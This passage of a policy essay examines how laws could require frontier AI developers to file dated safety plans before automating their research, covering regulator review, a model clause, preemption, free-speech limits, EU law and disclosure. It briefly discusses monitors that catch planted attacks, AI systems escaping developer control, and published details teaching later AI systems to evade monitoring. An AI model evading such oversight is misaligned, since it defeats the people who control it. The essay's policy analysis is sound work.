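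ARI would keep companies' filings on automated research confidential, except for summaries of safety, evaluation and oversight. IFP favours more openness, arguing that leading developers in the United States and China probably already know most of the industry-wide technical measures. Pachocki made a similar judgement when he published OpenAI's perplexity figures. He acknowledged that they would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

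The regulator would need to see the entire dated plan. The public mainly needs to know three things, none of which would help anyone steal a model: whether the company filed on time, whether the regulator accepted the plan, and which milestones the company has missed.

### Who decides whether the plan is good enough?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, the structured arguments that Meta also plans to develop. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using them for frontier training runs, but called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model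 earns rewards for completing tasks.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now has to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI said the new requirements slow releases, which suggests they are more than a formality.

A safety case is an argument about a particular system, so no company could write a full one now for a system it expects in 2028. But the company could show how it plans to be ready to write one in time. A reviewer can judge that plan today by checking that each danger has a safeguard, that early versions of the safeguards work on current models, and that the schedule fits the forecast. A statute might call such a plan "credible", the word American law uses for large banks' resolution plans. OpenAI has argued that common standards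 could define "high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Reviewers would need such a definition to treat companies consistently.

Somebody outside the company then has to apply the standard. ARI distinguishes between compliance, which is whether a company follows its framework, and adequacy, which is whether the framework is good enough. Private examiners could eventually check compliance, but ARI would always leave adequacy to the government. The regulator would use its own judgement to set minimum standards, and could learn from the best companies' practices but require more than they do. No existing law on frontier AI gives an official this job.

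OpenAI's blueprint is weaker here. Its yearly outside audit would check compliance. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards but could not block a release.

OpenAI also assumes that a market of private assessors will develop. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government reviewers could probably start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. They would need staff and money. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI and has previously suggested a minimum of 184 staff. The timing rule would ease their work a little, because companies with different forecasts would file in different months.

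Even well-funded reviewers would have to take some things on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four "AI Assurance Levels" and recommend that the most advanced developers reach level 2 soon. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A law could require level 2 now and raise the requirement as auditing improves.

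Reviewers who work inside the company might catch some of what an audit misses, because they can see whether anyone is working on the monitor that the plan describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body might produce useful tests, but if it also approved its founders' plans, the companies would still be judging their own plans.

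### What if the plan is missing or rejected?

Under OpenAI's blueprint, if CAISI ran out of time to evaluate a model, the company could release it without penalty. Khan calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission", because the rule would be weakest when the regulator was busiest. Khan suggests giving the regulator a limited extension instead.

The same problem is less serious for a plan, because there is more time. If a company files 15 months before it expects to automate its research, it can safely carry on for a while after the regulator misses a deadline. The delay uses up some of the time for building safeguards, but no dangerous system has arrived yet. But the company should not be allowed to automate its research until the regulator has accepted a plan. Since a regulator could then block a company by doing nothing, the law should name an official who must decide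 by a final date, and let the company go to court if that official does not.

If a plan is late or rejected, the law should restrict the work it covers, because fines alone would probably fail for the reasons given earlier. Until the regulator accepted a plan, the company could not hand over any more of its research to AI, but it could keep selling its existing models and using AI for safety research. IFP's idea of "pacing" would redirect resources in a similar way. If the forecast proved wrong, this limit would do much less harm than a general halt.

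ARI's emergency power would not be a suitable way to enforce a dated requirement. Senior officials could order a company to stop, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, and the court would need substantial evidence of "present or imminent severe harm". A company's lack of a plan for a 2028 system would rarely meet that test. ARI also wants each framework to state the conditions for stopping, and says a company should halt development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. That rule would be easier to adapt to cover a rejected plan.

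Amodei has gone further than most company leaders by calling for a law that could stop a company from training or deploying more capable models unless they meet matching safety standards. He also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing this wait to a "control rod" that keeps automated research from accelerating out of control. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

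A waiting period gives people time to test a finished model, but even 90 days is only about a quarter of the time needed for a 12-month construction project. The waiting period would work better alongside a plan, because the company could use the time to check safeguards it had already built.

Some critics think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts expect Amodei's proposals to leave the most dangerous advances untouched, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Someone who wants a ban may see a planning duty as permission to build superintelligence after filing a plan. That is fair if nobody can reject the plan, but if a regulator can, a company with no credible way to control its system would have to stop before building it.

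Small drafting choices can decide whether a regulator has this power. In October 2026, a draft bill leaked from Anthropic, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A power to hold back research would also face constitutional objections, but a planning law without that power would depend on a developer's goodwill when it had the most to lose by stopping.

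### How often should the plan change?

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, then over a year it grows by a factor of

2^(12/4) = 2³ = 8.

If a model could handle a one-day task at one yearly review, a model at the next review could handle an eight-day task. This increase depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be 16-fold with the three months that Chan and colleagues used, and about 3.3-fold with the roughly seven months that IFP cites.

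Task length is also an imperfect measure of progress. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, and METR's usual figure is the length at which a model succeeds only half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) explains that METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An eightfold increase in task length also doesn't mean eight times the danger, because AI might get much better at long programming jobs and still choose poor experiments. But even a threefold change is a lot for a company to leave out of its plan until the next yearly review.

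A quantity that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between quarterly reviews. ARI proposes quarterly filings on automated research, modelled on the reports that listed companies send to American financial regulators. A company would also have four business days to report any material change in how far it had automated its research. A dated plan could follow the same schedule. Most updates could be short, with the latest forecast and the status of each milestone. The company would have to revise the whole plan if its forecast moved by more than three months or an important safeguard failed its test.

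The regulator's approval would also need an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, so that the findings lapse if those assumptions stop being true. A regulator could approve a plan on the same basis. If the approval rested on the assumption that AI would do less than half of the company's research until 2028, and AI was doing 60% by mid-2027, the company would have to submit a new plan.

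Frequent revision gives a company many chances to weaken its commitments. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical standard as safety science advances, as long as the public was no less safe. The same rule for plans would let a company replace its monitor with a better method but not a worse one. It answers part of Karnofsky's objection to rigid promises, because staff wouldn't have to keep working on a safeguard that had become pointless. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the new method was as good, and companies and regulators would sometimes disagree.

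### Which proposals contain dates?

Several of the 2026 proposals contain deadlines, but most of those deadlines start only after an event, such as the completion of a model or a change inside the company.

| Proposal | Deadlines | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Yearly audits; a time limit of unstated length for CAISI's evaluations | The calendar; a planned release |
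| ARI's blueprint (August) | Quarterly filings; four business days for a material change; the whole law expires after nine years | The calendar; a change in automation; enactment |
| IFP's guidelines for rapid progress | None | CAISI would write them before they are needed |
| OpenAI's safety cases (September) | None | Frontier training runs |
| Pachocki's common limits (November) | None | A model's perplexity and other measurements |
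| Amodei's principles (November) | A wait of 60 to 90 days | A finished frontier model |
| Brundage and colleagues' audit levels (January) | None; level 2 is a near-term goal | No fixed event |

None of these proposals would require developers to have a plan ready before a capability is forecast to arrive. Pachocki's comes close in another way, because developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could monitor AI well enough. OpenAI took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The company wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

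Pachocki did not specify what developers would have to achieve before crossing the limit, or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A company without a plan could also reach the limit without a working monitor, and would then have to stop or persuade everyone to move the limit. Pachocki thinks major advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, so any company that accepts his proposal already has reason to start planning.

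### A model clause

The sample text below shows one way to combine the parts. No legislature has proposed it, and the numbers are placeholders. "Office" stands for whichever regulator the legislature chooses.

> **Plan for automated research**
>
> 1. *Trigger.* Every covered developer shall file a plan for automated research. "Automated research" means that AI systems conduct at least 90% of the developer's AI research, measured by computing power, without a person approving each step.
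>
> 2. *Due date.* The plan is due 15 months before the date by which the developer sees a 10% chance of automated research, or 30 days after AI systems first conduct 25% of its AI research on the same measure, whichever comes first. If that date is earlier than 90 days after this section takes effect, the plan is due on the 90th day. The developer shall use the forecast on which it bases its investments. The Office may set an earlier date on the advice of an independent panel.
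>
> 3. *Contents.* The plan shall state the forecast and its assumptions, the safeguards, the schedule and resources for building them, the test for each safeguard with results to date, and the action the developer will take if a safeguard is not ready.
>
> 4. *Standard and review.* The Office shall accept the plan if the evidence shows that the developer can finish and test its safeguards before automated research begins. It shall decide within 90 days, may extend that period once by 60 days, and shall publish its decision with reasons. If it does not decide in time, the developer may ask a court to order a decision.
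>
> 5. *Consequence.* No developer may begin automated research without an accepted plan. Until the Office accepts a plan, a developer whose plan is late or rejected may not increase the share of its AI research that AI systems conduct. This limit does not apply to safety research.
>
> 6. *Revision.* The developer shall update the plan every three months and report any material change in automation within four business days. It may not weaken a safeguard without the Office's approval.

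## What legal limits would a dated requirement meet?

If California or New York enacted the model clause, the federal government might try to block it. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can say which state laws it displaces, or a court can find that a state law interferes with a federal one. Both require a federal law, and Congress has not passed one on frontier AI safety. In the year to November 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws came from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

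| Federal measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a new state duty to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order against state AI laws | In force since December 2025 | The state risks a lawsuit and some federal money, but its law stands |
| White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills | Would probably block the duty for three years |
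| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee | Would probably block the duty with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Full text not yet public | Would let the duty stand if it protects people more than the federal rules |

### What the White House can do without Congress

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, including any that make developers disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment. States with listed laws can lose some federal broadband money. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state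 laws.

A duty to plan would be an obvious candidate for the list, but it would stay in force. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force does not in itself displace any state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court to block the duty. The FCC would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers, which is doubtful because its job is to regulate communications.

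In April 2026 xAI challenged a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled, so the case settled little. The department's argument would not apply to a duty to plan, which has nothing to do with race or sex. No Justice Department suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to be public.

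Political pressure may matter more than lawsuits. In February 2026 the Republican White House wrote to the Senate leader in Utah's Republican-controlled legislature that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

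xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders. Courts read the Constitution as limiting state laws that burden trade between states, and this could be a real problem for the model clause, which forbids a developer to begin automated research without an accepted plan wherever it does the research. The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023, when it rejected one against a California law on pork from closely confined pigs, most of which farmers raised in other states. But that law covered pork sold in California. New York would be on weaker ground if it stopped a Californian company from running experiments in Texas. It could limit the rule to research done in New York, but then the company could simply do the research elsewhere.

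On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord, so it cannot override a state law, but companies may cite it to argue that a state duty is unnecessary. The auditor could be useful if a company chose to write a dated plan, but the accord gives nobody the power to demand one.

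### What Congress could do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a draft in June 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that it would ban states from regulating how developers build models, and that the ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress passed such a ban in January 2027, it would last until January 2030, about a year after the hypothetical developer expects AI to run all its research. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill and plans to reintroduce it, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

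The two representatives then moved the rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9, which has no expiry date, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. A duty to plan passed in 2027 would be new under either interpretation.

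Section 9 would probably override most of the model clause. The section covers disclosure "to any State, member of the public, or other person", so a state could not avoid it by keeping the plans confidential. It also covers any outside approval a developer must obtain as a condition of developing a model, so the regulator could not accept or reject a plan.

A blunter state law, such as one that let AI do no more than half of a company's research, might survive because it would require no disclosure, audit or report. Read literally, the bill would stop a state from requiring a plan but let it ban the research. A developer would reply that another part of section 9 suggests Congress meant to keep states out of AI development altogether, because it protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no obligations on how developers build models.

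In exchange, the bill could make a federal dated requirement possible. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. The bill's list of subjects closely follows SB 53's and has no forecast or schedule, but the Under Secretary could plausibly add both. Licensed private verifiers would then judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate. The bill's emergency power to halt a model's development requires a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so it would suit a dated requirement no better than ARI's would.

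The bill may change considerably before a vote. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the preemption clause into a floor, which would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the reworked bill would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trump could also veto the bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

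Under a federal floor, a state's dated requirement would survive if it counted as more protective than the federal rules. It seems likely to qualify, but a developer could argue that paperwork takes staff away from safety work and so protects nobody. The outcome would depend largely on who decides, and Congress could avoid the argument by stating that states may require plans.

There is a good case for requiring plans nationally. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states. Consistency is particularly important for a dated requirement, because if California and New York defined automated research differently, a company could have to produce two plans on two dates for the same system, and one state could reject a plan the other had accepted. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should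 handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But until Congress sets such a standard, preemption would remove the states' power to require plans without creating a federal duty to replace it.

### Could a developer refuse on free-speech grounds?

A national law would avoid preemption, but the First Amendment would still apply. It limits what any American government can make people say, so a developer could argue that a required plan is compelled speech.

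Courts are fairly lenient when the required statement is factual. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. Under that ruling, a government can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

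The Court narrowed this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court did not apply the lenient test because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

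The reports at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) more closely resemble a safety framework. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other contested categories. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that this requirement would probably compel companies to express opinions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court thought California would probably fail that test, and the state agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce those parts of the law.

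A published forecast of superintelligence could fall on either side. California's best argument would be that the law requires a company to disclose a fact about itself. The model clause requires the company to publish the forecast it uses for its investments, and an examiner can check whether the published figure matches the one the board saw. American securities law has long required listed companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties, even though these concern the future.

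The developer would answer that an opinion is still an opinion when it is copied into a form. Experts disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive, and some doubt that it ever will. A company required to publish a date next to a list of dangers would in effect be telling the public that its product may be catastrophic. The developer would also argue that the lenient test is for commercial speech, such as advertising, and that a plan for internal research doesn't offer anything for sale.

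How the legislature words the duty could therefore decide the case.

| What the company must state | How a court would probably see it |
|---|---|
| "Our monitor caught 91 of 100 planted attacks in June." | A fact about a test |
| "The forecast our board used in May gives a 10% chance of automated research by March 2028." | A fact about a document, though the company could say the forecast is still an opinion |
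| "We will create superintelligence by 2030." | A contested prediction |
| "Our research could endanger the public." | An opinion that the company may not hold |

A law that required only the first two kinds of statement, and let the company add that it doubted the forecast, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. But a company with no written forecast would have nothing to disclose, so a cautious developer might stop writing forecasts down. Requiring developers to write a forecast would close that gap but make the law easier to challenge in court.

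Courts have said little about AI disclosure laws. In Colorado, xAI argued that the required disclosures were compelled speech, but the state replaced the law before a judge ruled on that argument. xAI also sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block that law while the case continued, partly because the law did not require xAI to give its opinions about the data. That reasoning helps a state defend a requirement to disclose test results, but this was an early ruling on a law about data the company had already used.

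A dispute over climate reporting is a better guide to how judges treat statements about the future. One California law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk law, which requires companies to assess what might happen to them, but not the emissions law, during an appeal. The court gave no reasons, and the difference may reflect only that the risk reports were due sooner.

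### Would a confidential filing fare better?

A law requiring a dated plan would probably face First Amendment limits, even if the plan stayed confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess how their services might harm children and write "a timed plan" to reduce the risks. The businesses had to give these assessments only to the Attorney General, on request. The court held that the requirement still compelled speech and was probably unconstitutional.

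The court rejected a confidential, dated plan to reduce a future risk, but its reasoning may not rule out a dated plan for AI. The court mainly objected that the law made businesses judge whether children might see harmful content, and so recruited them to censor lawful speech for the state. It suggested that a duty to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government might be acceptable. A plan to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control wouldn't require the developer to judge anyone's speech.

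The state could also argue that it needs the paperwork to regulate dangerous work. For decades, chemical plants have had to file accident plans with the Environmental Protection Agency that describe a worst-case release that has not happened. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the state could defend a confidential filing more easily than publication, because the filing serves the same safety purpose without making the company address the public. If the regulator later announced that it had rejected a plan, the government would be speaking, so the company could hardly call the announcement compelled speech.

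### How far does EU law stretch?

In Europe, the harder question is what the AI Act allows the Code of Practice to require. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" that "may stem from the development" of their models. Article 52 also covers future events, since it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's test for systemic risk. But these duties apply to companies that provide such models. On a narrow reading, companies would have no duty in 2027 concerning a 2028 system that nobody has begun to train.

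The AI Office could avoid this limit for automated research, because Article 55 also covers risks from the *use* of a model, and a company that automates its research uses its current model to build the next one. The Code could therefore include a dated plan among the measures for managing the current model's risks. It would be harder to justify requiring a plan for a superintelligent system that a company expects to build by an unrelated method.

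Article 56 adds that the Code's measures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Requiring a dated plan would be easy to justify for a company that expects to automate its research within two years, but hard to justify for one that only adapts other companies' models. The article also allows performance indicators, which could include milestones for building a safeguard.

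Revising the Code does not require a vote in the European Parliament. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates reviews, and then it and the AI Board assess whether the text is adequate. The first Code took about ten months to draft. Article 56 does not require the Office to wait for the review due by summer 2027, but if the Office did wait and the redraft took as long as the first, a new text would appear around May 2028, the month in which the hypothetical developer thinks it has an even chance of having a tier-3 model.

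Companies could decline to sign a stronger Code, so the AI Office could insist on a dated plan only if Article 55 itself supported the demand. Once the EU adopts harmonised standards for the Article 55 duties, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover. If those standards did not require dated plans, companies could follow them and ignore the Code. To be sure of binding every developer, the Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act.

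### Who should see the plan?

American speech law and companies' commercial interests both favour confidential plans. But regulators and the public can check different things, and a confidential plan would go without the public's scrutiny. If a dated plan followed SB 53's rule on redactions, the public might see little of what matters.

| Part of the plan | What a regulator with full access could check | What the public could check after redactions |
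|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Whether it matches the forecast behind the company's computing purchases | Probably nothing, because the date is commercially valuable |
| Test results | Whether the logs support them, and which attacks got through | At most the share of attacks the monitor caught |
| Schedule | Whether staff are really working on each safeguard | Whether the company met any milestones it left in |
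| Unsolved problems | Whether the company left out any that its own researchers have raised | Very little, because a list of weaknesses helps attackers |

Redactions would remove the most text from the parts where a weak plan is easiest to spot. Many would be justified, because hackers could use the details and a later AI system trained on public text could learn from them how to evade monitoring. But a company has the same grounds for removing a description of a clever safeguard as for removing an admission that it has none, and outside readers can't tell which was removed.

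The public's one advantage over a regulator is that it has more people. An academic who has seen a similar monitor fail might spot a flaw in a plan that a small government office had accepted. Outsiders can also compare a published forecast with what executives tell investors. If plans are confidential, the regulator has to catch every mistake itself, and nobody outside will know if it stops checking.

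A state that promised to keep forecasts secret could not easily publish them later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but owes nothing if the company knew when it filed that the government could release them. A planning law should therefore specify from the start what the regulator may publish and when. The regulator could, for example, release the full forecast after two years, when the predicted date would be less useful to competitors but would still show how well the company had predicted its own progress.

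Legislators could also let more people read the plans without publishing them. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers access to unredacted material at any time, while the public would see redacted audit reports. In 1999, Congress limited access to chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios after officials warned that terrorists could use them if the Environmental Protection Agency posted them online. People can read the scenarios in federal reading rooms and take notes, but they can't make copies. The same arrangement would suit parts of an AI plan that local officials or university researchers should see but companies shouldn't post online. It would be too risky for details of how to defeat a monitor, because readers could write them down.
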